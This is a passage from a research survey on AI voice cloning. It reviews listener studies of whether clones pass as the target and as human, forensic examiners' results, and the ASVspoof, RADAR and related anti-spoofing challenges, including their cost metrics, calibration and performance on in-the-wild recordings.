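Voice actors are a hard case, and error rates are probably lower for ordinary speakers, as Kato's comparisons with recordings from the general public suggest. The match rates for listed actors may also be too high, because the recordings used for cloning overlapped with those used to compute the average embeddings. Still, a developer who reports that software accepted 68% of its clones as the target should also report how often the same software accepted a different person.

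### The two questions for listeners

Listening tests use one of two questions. "Is this the same person?" measures likeness, and "Is this a real recording?" measures realism.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put the two questions to separate groups. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person, using the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice company. The test clips averaged 5.4 seconds and ranged from under one second to 53 seconds.

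In the first test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether one person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings from one person, for 83% of the pairs that matched a real recording with its clone, and for 11% of the pairs from two people. The 11% figure shows that listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. Barrington and colleagues had made the task harder by using an encoder to pair people with similar voices.

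The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real recordings and mistook 39% of the clones for real speech. The clones therefore did much better on likeness than on realism, and someone who isn't expecting a fake may consider only likeness.

*VIPBench* is a larger and more recent test of likeness. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures with clones made by Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. The clips averaged 11.6 seconds. Listeners accepted the clone as the same speaker in 59% of responses, which looks far worse than Barrington and colleagues' result.

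Much of the gap disappears once real recordings provide the scale. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted a second real recording of the same person only 69% of the time, and they mistook a different person of similar age, gender and accent for the target 26% of the time. If 0 stands for a different person and 1 for another real recording of the target, the clones reached

(59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 0.77

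The same calculation with the medians from Barrington and colleagues gives 0.81. The two studies roughly agree, although the other figure is based on averages.

The raw numbers probably differ because of how the recordings were collected. Barrington and colleagues used speakers who had answered a series of prompts through one web application, so a pair of clips often shared a microphone and room. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts. When they played two segments of the same recording, acceptance rose to 91%.

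### Realism depends on what else listeners hear

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested only whether cloned voices sound human. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each, and 50 listeners heard one sentence from every person and every clone. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance.

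How often listeners judged the same real recordings to be human depended on the other voices in the test. When Lavan and colleagues mixed the recordings with invented AI voices that copied nobody, which were easier to spot, another 50 listeners judged 81% of the real voices to be human. A third group heard real voices, invented voices and clones together, and judged 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones to be human. The claim that "70% of listeners thought the clone was human" is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for real voices in the same test.

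| Study | Question | Listeners | Clip length | Clones | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person? | 304 | 5.4 s on average | 83% "same" (median) | 100% "same" (median) |
| Tang and Groh | Same person? | 1,290 | 11.6 s on average | 59% "same" | 69% "same" |
| Barrington and colleagues | Real or AI? | 300 | 5.4 s on average | 39% "real" | 67% "real" |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | Human or AI? | 50 | One sentence | 58% "human" | 62% "human" |
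| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices added | Human or AI? | 50 | One sentence | 70% "human" | 72% "human" |

Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the real ones. Listeners in other tests say they rely on such sounds, so removing them may have made the real voices seem less human and the clones harder to detect. But background noise had no measurable effect on listeners' performance in the study by Barrington and colleagues, even though those listeners often mentioned it as a clue.

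Distrust of real speech may be growing. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged real clips and fakes from 138 speech systems. Not all of the fakes were voice clones. Players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%. The two results aren't fully comparable, because some of the real clips in the new game came from collections that did not exist in 2021. Players caught 61% of the fakes from commercial systems, the same rate Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs.

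### Experts can confirm the voice and miss the fake

Forensic voice examiners report a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the evidence fits the claim that two recordings come from one person than the claim that they come from two. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that they come from one person. The ratio does not measure whether a machine produced the speech.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two of the three examiners who routinely did such work in the Czech Republic. The examiners listened to English and Czech recordings through headphones. They recognised as synthetic about 64% of the sentences in recordings made entirely by a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, compared with 94% of the English sentences and 84% of the Czech ones from YourTTS, an older open system.

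One examiner then analysed 20 Czech recordings with the usual forensic software, knowing that some might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings had likelihood ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four complete ElevenLabs clones scored within that range, at 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. One of these two clones had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the real reference.

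Recordings with only one synthetic sentence among four were harder still. All four that used ElevenLabs had ratios in the genuine range, and the examiner flagged only one of them. The software calculated a single score for each recording, so the three real sentences outweighed the synthetic one. To test whether a model can insert a convincing sentence into a real recording, a tester would need to score that sentence separately.

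Individual listeners can also make opposite errors. In the Czech listening test, one examiner accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 ElevenLabs fakes, while the other caught all 16 fakes but accepted only 5 of the genuine sentences. Pooling their results would hide this difference. However, two people are too few to show how common either pattern is, and both examiners reported low certainty in nearly all their wrong answers.

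### Where software and listeners disagree

Encoders generally match clones to their targets more readily than people do. In *VIPBench*, the four most accurate encoders distinguished clones of the right speaker from clones of other speakers with an equal error rate of 3.0% to 4.6%, but listeners heard a different person in 41% of their responses to clones of the right speaker. A bank's software could therefore accept a cloned voice that sounds wrong to a relative of the customer.

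Tang and Groh also tested how well similarity scores predict listeners' answers. Because listeners disagree with each other, no predictor could explain all the variation in their answers. The best encoder, resemblyzer, explained 61% of the variation that they estimated could be explained. It predicted human judgments at least as well as the four encoders that were most accurate at speaker verification, although its equal error rate on real recordings was 12% and theirs were under 2%. Accuracy at verification is apparently different from agreement with human listeners.

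At high similarity scores, listeners answered "same" less often for clones and blended voices than the pattern for real recordings would predict. This was true of all eleven models. Developers who use only real speech to estimate how often people will accept a voice with a given score will therefore tend to overestimate how convincing their clones are. However, nearly all the evidence comes from one cloning system, and a follow-up with a second was too small to be conclusive.

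### Listeners who know the voice

The listeners in most of these tests judged strangers' voices, but a caller posing as a relative has to convince someone who has heard the real voice for years. In *VIPBench*, listeners could name the public figure in only about a fifth of the trials, even with four names to choose from.

Familiarity with a voice could make a listener better or worse at judging a copy. A person who knows the target remembers the voice in detail and may notice a wrong accent or an odd rhythm, but may also stop paying attention to flaws after recognising the voice. The available experiments show signs of both effects.

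Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character cloned voices that its listeners already knew. Seventeen students heard their lecturer's voice, and 65 followers of two online content creators heard those creators' voices. Followers often commented that they recognised the voice but that it differed from the original. The study measured impressions of personality, not how many people the clones would have fooled, and it used open cloning systems that are no longer among the best.

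*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which participants heard a voice clone of a professor they knew. They correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases, whereas accuracy was between 60% and 80% in most of the other studies reviewed. Familiarity evidently didn't protect these listeners, although differences between the systems and the tests could explain the gap.

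Kato describes a survey of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who appears online as an animated character. The viewers compared pairs of acted human voices and did better when a pair included the performer they followed than when both voices were unfamiliar. They also readily accepted voices as matching, and 56% judged two different people to be the same person. The test used no cloned voices and only one trial of each kind, but it shows that familiarity can make people more willing to accept a voice as well as better at recognising it.

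*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent biased people's decisions about whether two recordings came from the same person. Many models copy a voice's timbre but lose its accent, so listeners might find their copies less like the person than the similarity scores suggest.

### Warnings, headphones and phone calls

Asking people "Is this real or AI?" warns them that they may be hearing a fake, so such tests measure how well people detect fakes when they are looking for them, not how well they do on an ordinary call. The identity test by Barrington and colleagues is closer to an ordinary call because its listeners did not know that AI was involved. But they still had to concentrate on the voice, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when they are attending to something else.

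More preparation seems to help only a little:

- Sun and colleagues describe an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly.
- Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20.
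- *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners any better at identifying them.

None of these results shows what happens when people receive a warning during a real call. A warning could also make people reject genuine callers, so a test of its value should include real voices and count how many listeners reject.

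Malinka and colleagues required headphones for their listening test, but Barrington and colleagues gave no instructions about equipment, Tang and Groh set no requirement, and Müller and Choong's players used whatever they had. All the listeners heard the clips as audio files, not over a telephone network. A phone line removes some high frequencies from speech, and background noise can mask small flaws. But the line may also remove details that help people recognise the target, so a tester can't assume that it always favours the clone.

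Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were better at recognising AI speech in longer clips, but also more likely to judge that two longer clips came from the same person. In the test of realism, listeners did better with unscripted speech than with read sentences. The researchers suggest that people who doubt a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the caller talking. However, the study used only recordings, and a fraudster who controls the conversation may not cooperate.

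Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote four short scripts that were closer to the content of a fraudulent call, covering bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. Human speakers and AI voices delivered each script both calmly and urgently. Twenty-two listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds and classified only 37.5% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing. They misidentified most of the AI clips and most of the human ones.

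With two human speakers and two AI voices, that result could depend heavily on the particular voices. The AI voices were not copies of real people, so the experiment measured realism, not impersonation. The speaker's delivery conveyed urgency, but the listeners had no money or relatives at stake. A test closer to real impersonation would play listeners a clone of someone they know over a phone line, without warning and while they were doing another task, and explain the deception afterwards. It would need the target's consent and careful ethical review.

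### Likeness in faces and writing

The software measurement works for faces with almost no changes, using a threshold set on real photographs. For video, the tester should report the worst frames as well as the average, because a likeness that fails whenever the head turns may still have a good average score. Even then, a score for still images will miss flaws in movement. Stiff faces were the most common complaint about the animated characters in the study by Kuch and colleagues.

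Viewers, like listeners, should be asked separately whether a copy looks real and whether it looks like the person. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. This shows that the portraits look real, but a portrait of an invented person can pass the same test.

A 2024 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues came closer to impersonation because it used genuine and fabricated speeches attributed to politicians most people know well. Barrington and colleagues report that people who watched the full videos were right at least 80% of the time and that people who heard only the sound did worse. According to Sun and colleagues, fabricated speeches were harder to spot with a synthetic voice than with a voice actor. The experiment doesn't isolate the face, though, because viewers could also judge by the voice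 or by whether the politician would say such a thing.

For writing, testers can use authorship verification software, which estimates whether one person wrote two texts, or authorship attribution software, which picks the likeliest author from a list. Both rely on habits such as the frequency of common words, punctuation and sentence length, or on embeddings of the text. The tester compares a generated text with real writing by the target and, as with voices, with writing by other people. The texts should cover similar subjects, since the software could otherwise link two emails only because both discuss the same project. Attribution software also needs a "none of these" option. Without one, it will name someone on the list even when the real author isn't on it.

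Only people who know an author's writing, such as colleagues or friends, can judge whether an email sounds like that author, though a stranger can judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. A fair test would give readers who know the author's writing genuine and generated messages of equal length, with names and signatures removed, and count how often they attribute each kind to the author.

Sun and colleagues report that participants in Groh's experiment who saw only transcripts of the speeches were worse at spotting fabricated ones than participants who could also hear or see the politician. This suggests that people familiar with a speaker have less evidence to judge by when they read than when they listen. But the readers were judging whether a speech was authentic, and they may have relied on its political content as much as its style, so their scores do not show how well a model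 can copy the way a politician writes.

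## What the anti-spoofing challenges test and what they found

A detector may still catch a copy that closely resembles the target. Most of the evidence on how often detectors succeed comes from public challenges. The organisers release labelled recordings for training and later a larger, unlabelled set, and each team returns a score for every unlabelled recording. This lets the organisers compare detectors on the same data, when their makers would otherwise have tested them on data they chose themselves.

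Researchers use "spoofing" to mean attempts to get past speaker verification with generated, converted or replayed speech. ASVspoof is named after automatic speaker verification (ASV), the software its organisers set out to protect.

### From 2015 to 2021

Sixteen teams entered the first challenge. The organisers, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (*ASVspoof 2015*, 2015), used speech from 106 people and ten methods of imitating them. The training data contained fakes from five of the methods, and the final test used all ten. The best equal error rate (EER) on the five familiar methods was 0.003%, but the same team's EER on the five new ones was 5.2%. The overall winner's EER was 0.4% on the familiar methods and 2.0% on the new ones.

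One of the new methods, MaryTTS, was far harder to detect than the rest. It is an open-source program that builds sentences by joining fragments of recorded speech, and error rates on it came close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The other nine methods used a vocoder, software that turns a numerical description of speech into sound. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains that the detectors had become too closely fitted to the signal-processing traces of the methods in the training data. The ranking largely hid this weakness because it averaged the EER over the ten methods. A detector that guessed on MaryTTS and was perfect on everything else would have averaged only 5%.

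The 2017 challenge covered only replayed recordings. According to King, researchers later found that flaws in its data, including stretches of pure digital silence, made some recordings trivial to classify.

By 2019, the fakes included speech generated by neural networks. Sixty-two teams took part in that year's challenge. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that the winning entry, which combined seven detectors, had an EER of 0.22% on generated and converted speech, compared with 4% to 7% for the leading single detectors.

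Again, one attack was much harder than the others, a voice conversion method that modified a speech waveform directly instead of building a new one. Nautsch and colleagues measured its effect with a score that combines the errors of the detector and the verification software. A score of 1 means that the detector adds nothing. A perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on this attack, because the verification software made errors of its own. The winning team scored 0.44, but the next four teams scored between 0.78 and 0.88.

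The 2019 challenge also included replayed speech, most of it simulated on a computer. The best entry had an EER of 0.39% on simulated replay and 31% on a hidden set of real replayed recordings. One of the organisers' simple baselines rose only from 11% to 13%, so it beat all the leading entries on the real recordings. A detector can evidently fit a simulation too closely to work well on real recordings. Nautsch and colleagues think that background noise in the real recordings caused most of the gap between the simulated and real results.

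In 2021, 54 teams entered, and the organisers sent the recordings through telephone networks and compression software. King reports that no detector of fake speech coped well with unfamiliar methods. A later analysis found that nearly all the detectors relied on traces in the parts of the recordings where nobody was speaking. After the challenge, researchers reached lower error rates with large pretrained speech models, which the 2021 rules had not allowed.

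### The design of ASVspoof 5

The fifth challenge drew 53 teams, and its organisers published the full results in April 2026 in *ASVspoof 5*, a paper with the same main title as their 2024 overview. The challenge used speech from nearly 2,000 people who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The recordings therefore varied much more in quality than those in earlier editions, which used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio.

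The training, development and evaluation sets had no speakers or attacks (methods of producing fakes) in common. The evaluation set contained 16 attacks, ranging from MaryTTS to recent zero-shot cloning systems, with about 139,000 real recordings and 542,000 fakes. The organisers put some of both through compression software or a simulated phone connection, which they had not done with the training data. According to the 2024 *ASVspoof 5* overview, they also cut the stretches without speech from the beginning and end of each evaluation recording. This removed some of what detectors had relied on in 2021.

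Teams could enter two tracks. In Track 1 they built a detector, which had only to separate real speech from fakes. In Track 2 the system also had to recognise the speaker. Each track had two sets of rules:

- In the closed condition, teams could train a detector only on the speech that the organisers supplied.
- In the open condition, they could add outside recordings and pretrained speech models, provided that these did not overlap with the speakers or recordings in the evaluation set.

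A pretrained speech model is a large neural network that has learned the general structure of speech from huge amounts of unlabelled recordings, often by predicting hidden passages. Two of the most common are wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. To make a detector, a team typically takes one of these models, which already represents real speech in detail, attaches a smaller classifier, and trains the two together on examples of real and fake speech.

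### Why the organisers replaced the equal error rate

*ASVspoof 5* gives two reasons for no longer ranking detectors by EER. One is the familiar problem that users have to set a threshold in advance, and the other is that the two kinds of error do not matter equally. The organisers therefore turned to a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

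The weight β depends on how much each error costs and how common fakes are:

β = (cost of rejecting a real recording × share of recordings that are real) / (cost of accepting a fake × share of recordings that are fake)

The organisers assumed that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a real recording, and that 5% of recordings are fake:

β = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90

The false alarm rate gets nearly twice the weight of the missed fake rate. A false alarm does only a tenth of the damage of a missed fake, but real recordings are 19 times as common as fakes.

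A detector that rejects 5% of real speech and accepts 4% of fakes has a cost of 1.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.135. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, because it rejects no real speech but lets every fake through. Rejecting everything gives a cost of 1.90.

The same result follows from counting errors. A thousand recordings would include 950 real ones and 50 fakes. On average, the detector would reject 47.5 of the real ones, at a cost of 1 each, and accept two of the fakes, at a cost of 10 each, for a total of 67.5. Without a detector, all 50 fakes would get through, for a total of 500. The detector's total is 13.5% of that. The DCF is the cost of using the detector as a fraction of the cost of having none, so a detector that scores 1 or more is no use to this user.

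Another user could need very different weights. If a bank expected one call in 1,000 to be fake and kept the same cost for each type of error, β would be about 100. The detector in the example would then have a cost of about 5, five times that of having no detector, and nearly all of it would come from rejecting genuine customers.

The organisers calculated the cost in two ways. The minimum cost uses the threshold that works best once the answers are known, and they ranked the Track 1 entries by it. The actual cost uses a threshold they fixed beforehand.

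### What detectors caught and missed

Pretrained models brought a large improvement. The best minimum cost was 0.244 in the closed condition and 0.075 in the open one. Team T45 entered both, and its minimum cost fell from 0.395 in the closed condition to 0.075 in the open one, while its EER fell from 14.3% to 2.6%. Among the open entries whose teams described their methods, the best one without a pretrained model came 26th out of 34. But the open rules also allowed more training data, and T45 used some extra kinds of artificially altered recordings, so the pretrained model may not account for the whole gain.

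Four of the top five teams in the open condition later ran their systems on a subset of 3,000 real and 3,000 fake recordings from the evaluation data. The systems' EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3%, close to their results on the full set. Their EERs on recordings from other collections exceeded 10%, with one exception.

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, which had also been very hard to detect in 2015. Two modern zero-shot systems were the easiest. MaryTTS joins fragments of recorded speech. Detectors may have missed the traces of this method again because none of the eight attacks in the training data used it, and because its fakes are real recordings except at the joins.

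When detectors used pretrained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest in the open condition was YourTTS, a zero-shot system from 2022, with a detection cost of 0.33. Yet the forensic examiners tested by Malinka and colleagues had little trouble recognising its English speech as synthetic. How natural a fake sounds apparently does not reliably predict how well software will detect it. A detector that catches the newest models may still miss an older one.

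Seven of the 16 attacks included changes designed to mislead detectors or verification software. These attacks were generally harder to detect than ordinary fakes, but the gap was much smaller in the open condition.

Compression also affected the results, and the hardest kind was Encodec, a codec that rebuilds the sound with a neural network. On Encodec recordings, the best closed-condition entry had a cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55. In the open condition, the median cost among the better half of entries was 0.26 for Encodec and less than 0.2 for other kinds of compression. Narrowband phone codecs, which discard the higher frequencies, were the next hardest.

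Neural codecs such as Encodec can leave traces in real speech much like those in fakes. *ASVspoof 5* counts a recording as fake only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so a real recording still counts as real after Encodec has rebuilt it. Some participants questioned this definition. The organisers concede that traces of a neural network may no longer be reliable evidence of a fake, and say that software for cleaning up noisy speech could leave similar traces. If more phones and calling apps adopt such tools, a detector that relies on these traces will flag more genuine callers as fake.

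### When the best ranking comes with unusable scores

T45 had the best minimum cost in the open condition, but at the threshold fixed beforehand its detector would have accepted every fake.

The organisers set their threshold by assuming that each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recording if the speech is real divided by its probability if the speech is fake. A score of 0 means that the two probabilities are equal, and a positive score favours real speech. Under the assumed costs, the best rule is to accept every recording that scores above −log β, or about −0.64. The detector then rejects a recording only when it is at least 1.9 times as probable under fake speech as under real speech.

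T45 had submitted scores between 0 and 1. They put the recordings in an excellent order, but all of them lay above −0.64. Team T27 ranked the recordings slightly less well but had calibrated its scores, and its cost at the fixed threshold was only a little above its minimum. The closed condition produced a similar contrast between teams T32 and T24:

| Team | Condition | EER | Minimum cost | Cost at the fixed threshold |
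|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | Open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 | Open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T32 | Closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24 | Closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |

T45's scores were probably estimates of the chance that a recording was real. A standard formula turns such a probability, *p*, into a score of the right kind:

new score = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The formula turns a probability of 0.9 into 2.2 and one of 0.2 into −1.4, which is below the threshold. It keeps the recordings in the same order, so the EER and the minimum cost don't change. When the organisers applied it to T45's scores, the costs fell sharply and came much closer to those of a perfectly calibrated detector.

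T45 had broken no rules, since the organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. The problem was common. At the fixed threshold, 14 of the 34 entries in the open condition had a cost of exactly 1, the same as accepting everything. Rescaling is easier than building a better detector, but somebody has to do it before the detector goes into use. T27's method fits the rescaling to examples, so it also needs labelled recordings similar to those the detector will judge.

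The minimum cost therefore only partly addresses the organisers' complaint about the EER. It weights the errors more sensibly, but it still depends on a threshold that nobody could have chosen in advance. The organisers say future editions may rank entries by a measure that accounts for calibration.

### When the system must also recognise the speaker

Track 2 is closer to what a bank needs. The system receives real speech from the target, real speech from other people, and fakes, and it should accept only the first. Its cost function has three terms:

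cost = 1.58 × (share of the target's recordings rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other people's recordings accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

The weight for other people is low because the organisers assumed that fewer than 1% of attempts would come from other people, compared with 5% from fakes. A system that accepts everybody would again score 1.

Speaker verification software without any detector had a cost of 0.69. Adding a weak detector, one of the standard baselines, gave almost no protection, lowering the cost only to 0.68. T45 won both conditions, with costs of 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open condition. For comparison, a system that rejected 2% of the target's recordings and accepted 1% of other people's and 5% of fakes would have a cost of about 0.075.

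Nearly all the leading teams used one speaker verification model and several detectors, as many as 12 for T45. *ASVspoof 5* takes this as a sign that teams had more to gain from better detection than from better verification. Track 2 represented phone and internet calls, so the organisers left out recordings compressed with Encodec, MP3 or M4A. The Track 2 results therefore don't cover the kind of compression that detectors handled worst in Track 1.

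### Other recent challenges

ADD (Audio Deep synthesis Detection), a series that began with Mandarin speech, produced much higher error rates under noisy conditions. King reports that in 2022 the best equal error rates were above 20% for fakes mixed with background noise and music, but below 5% for recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. Only three of the 42 teams beat the organisers' best baseline. The 2023 edition added a task that required teams to find the fake part of a recording.

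SAFE (Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation) followed in 2025, and several new challenges appeared in 2026. Of these, the *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the most recognisable set of speech generators. Its evaluation set had 102,726 recordings in six varieties of English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten systems, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Cartesia and Qwen3-TTS. The organisers altered many of the recordings, real and fake, with compression, echo, background music and brief dropouts to imitate what happens to sound online.

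The best team had an EER of 5.1%, the second 5.7% and the third 8.0%. The organisers' baseline, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with a well-established classifier and was trained on fakes from ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 42.6%. A pretrained speech model is evidently not enough by itself, and the examples that teams use to train it as a detector matter a great deal.

Practice results did not reliably predict the final ranking. The leading team in the English practice round had an EER of 1.3% in practice and 5.7% in the final, while another team improved from 16.0% to 8.0% and rose from tenth place to third. Luong and colleagues still ranked teams by EER, so their results do not show how many of these detectors would have worked at a threshold fixed in advance. They also used the commercial services' stock voices instead of cloning chosen people, so more than 40% of the fakes tested whether a detector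 could recognise synthetic speech, but not whether it could detect a copy of a particular person's voice.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge that judged each team's final decisions. Its speech track used fakes from 26 methods absent from the training data. Some of the real speech came from phones, smart glasses and microphones in cars. Teams could use general pretrained models but not outside collections of fakes.

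The winner of the speech track scored a macro-F1 of 90.7%, and the runner-up scored 86.7%. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for real speech and one for fakes. Each F1 score combines the share of recordings in that class that the detector found with the share of recordings it put in that class that belonged there. Unlike the EER, macro-F1 depends on the threshold that the team chose.

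A macro-F1 of 90.7% and an EER of 5% can reflect similar performance. The organisers list about 20,000 real recordings in an evaluation set of roughly 146,000. A detector that misjudged 5% of the real recordings and 5% of the fakes would wrongly accept about 6,300 fakes, so only three-quarters of the recordings it accepted would be real. Its F1 score would be 84% for real speech and 97% for fakes, which gives a macro-F1 of about 90.5%. The winning team's error rates for real and fake recordings may have differed.

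In the ImageCLEF 2026 deepfake task, teams make fakes as well as detect them. Kim (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, explains that each team in the generation part produces 480 utterances in the voices of 16 target speakers. The organisers score the sound quality, the accuracy of the words and the similarity to the speaker, and multiply the result by a score for getting past detectors. Of these challenges, this one comes closest to testing impersonation capability, because a fake that evades detection still scores poorly if it does not resemble the target. But software measures the resemblance, and it often accepts copies that listeners reject.

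### What a challenge can show

A challenge gives good evidence about which of its detectors works best on its own recordings. It can also isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new kind of compression. Error rates from different challenges are much harder to compare. The best EER was 0.22% in 2019 and 2.59% in ASVspoof 5, where the detectors were more advanced but the speakers, recording conditions and fakes had all changed. The two baselines that did badly in ASVspoof 5 used designs that had performed well on the earlier data.

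These figures also do not measure the error rate on an ordinary phone line. ASVspoof 5 used only English, and its speakers read books aloud, without interruptions or requests for money. Luong and colleagues point out that apps and social networks may process sound in ways their simulation does not reproduce, and the replay results from 2019 show how much such differences can matter.

Challenges also influence which detectors researchers build. King warns that teams may converge on a few proven approaches because a novel one is risky in a public contest. The ASVspoof 5 organisers noticed that their leading entries altered the training data and combined detectors in different ways, but often used the same underlying models. Detectors that share an underlying model may all miss the same fakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

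A challenge's average score is also of little use for predicting how well detectors will catch fakes from a voice-cloning model that did not exist when the organisers collected their samples. The results for individual attacks are more useful because they show how badly a good detector can fail on an unfamiliar method. Wu and colleagues likewise argued in 2015 that if fraudsters concentrate on the attacks that work best, the error rates for those attacks matter more than the average.

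## Why detectors do worse on recordings from the wild

In-the-wild data are real and fake recordings that researchers collect from sources such as social media instead of making them for a test. Most detectors make more errors on these recordings than on challenge data, but the size of the increase varies widely with the training data, the pretrained model inside the detector and the recordings the tester chooses.

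### The same detectors on other collections

Four of the leading teams in ASVspoof 5 also ran their systems on samples from older ASVspoof challenges and from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians. *ASVspoof 5* gives these equal error rates (EERs) for two of them:

| Collection | Team T27 | Team T43 |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 10.6% |
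| ASVspoof 2019 | 17.33% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 18.7% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.63% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 13.37% | 6.85% |

T27's error rate on In-the-Wild was about four times its rate on the challenge data. But its error rate was even higher on the 2019 data, which consist of studio recordings and older fakes, so modern fakes and messy recordings can't explain the whole increase. T43 did much better on In-the-Wild, but it had the highest error rate of the four teams on the 2019 data.

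The organisers then trained a single detector design, based on the pretrained model wav2vec 2.0, on different combinations of the ASVspoof training sets and tested it on 14 collections. Some of the EERs were:

| Test collection | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 12.30% | 10.68% | 2.50% | 2.01% | 3.06% |
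| ASVspoof 5 | 19.60% | 10.86% | 10.55% | 12.18% | 11.67% |
| Codecfake | 36.53% | 34.10% | 21.68% | 25.88% | 25.09% |
| All 14, pooled | 25.95% | 21.84% | 15.20% | 12.65% | 14.09% |

Replacing the 2019 training data with ASVspoof 5 cut the EER on In-the-Wild from about 11% to 2.5%. No combination of training sets brought the EER below 21% on Codecfake, a collection of speech generated with neural codecs. More training data did not always help. The detector trained on all three sets did slightly worse on In-the-Wild than the one trained on two.

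When trained on ASVspoof 5, the detector made four times as many errors on that challenge's own evaluation set as on In-the-Wild. The difficulty of classifying a recording seems to depend mostly on how closely it resembles the detector's training examples, and coming from social media evidently does not make a recording hard to classify by itself.

But training data cannot be the only factor. T27 was allowed to use the same ASVspoof 5 speech, yet its EER on In-the-Wild was 13.37%. Its system used a different pretrained model, which may be part of the reason. In *DeepFense*, which presents a toolkit for comparing detectors, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pretrained model accounted for most of the variation in performance, although carefully selected training data also helped on unfamiliar collections.

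In-the-Wild contains only English speech. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected 28 hours of real and fake speech of 180 public figures in 14 languages, from seven platforms including YouTube, TikTok and X. They counted a clip as fake if its poster said AI had made it, or if the words were clearly out of character and a check against verified speeches supported that conclusion. They left out doubtful cases.

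Eleven published detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50% on this collection, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One of them had an EER of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019 and 7.25% on In-the-Wild, but 49.4% on this collection. Li and colleagues then trained that design separately on each of eight collections. Training on SpoofCeleb, whose speakers are more varied than those of ASVspoof 2019, gave the lowest EER, 27.65%.

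Some of the difficulty may come from how ML-ITW was assembled. Its YouTube clips include 5,948 real and only 531 fake, while its clips from the Chinese platform Douyin include 182 real and 1,149 fake. A detector that responds to a platform's compression could therefore make many errors that have little to do with the fakes.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), gives the most thorough account of how one of these collections was assembled. The material came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated, and from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit links or files they suspected were fake. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 1,975 images and 56.5 hours of audio. The audio consists of 1,110 real and 710 fake recordings in 42 languages, averaging nearly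 two minutes each.

Seven people labelled the collection by looking for each item's original source, consulting fact-checking organisations and examining the item for signs of AI generation. They marked items they could not decide on as "unknown" and excluded them. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with 7.9% of the audio labels, but nearly all of these disagreements involved the "unknown" label. Only 0.6% were between real and fake. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

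The tests covered three open audio detectors, first as released and then after retraining on 60% of the collection. The scores after retraining are for the remaining 40%.

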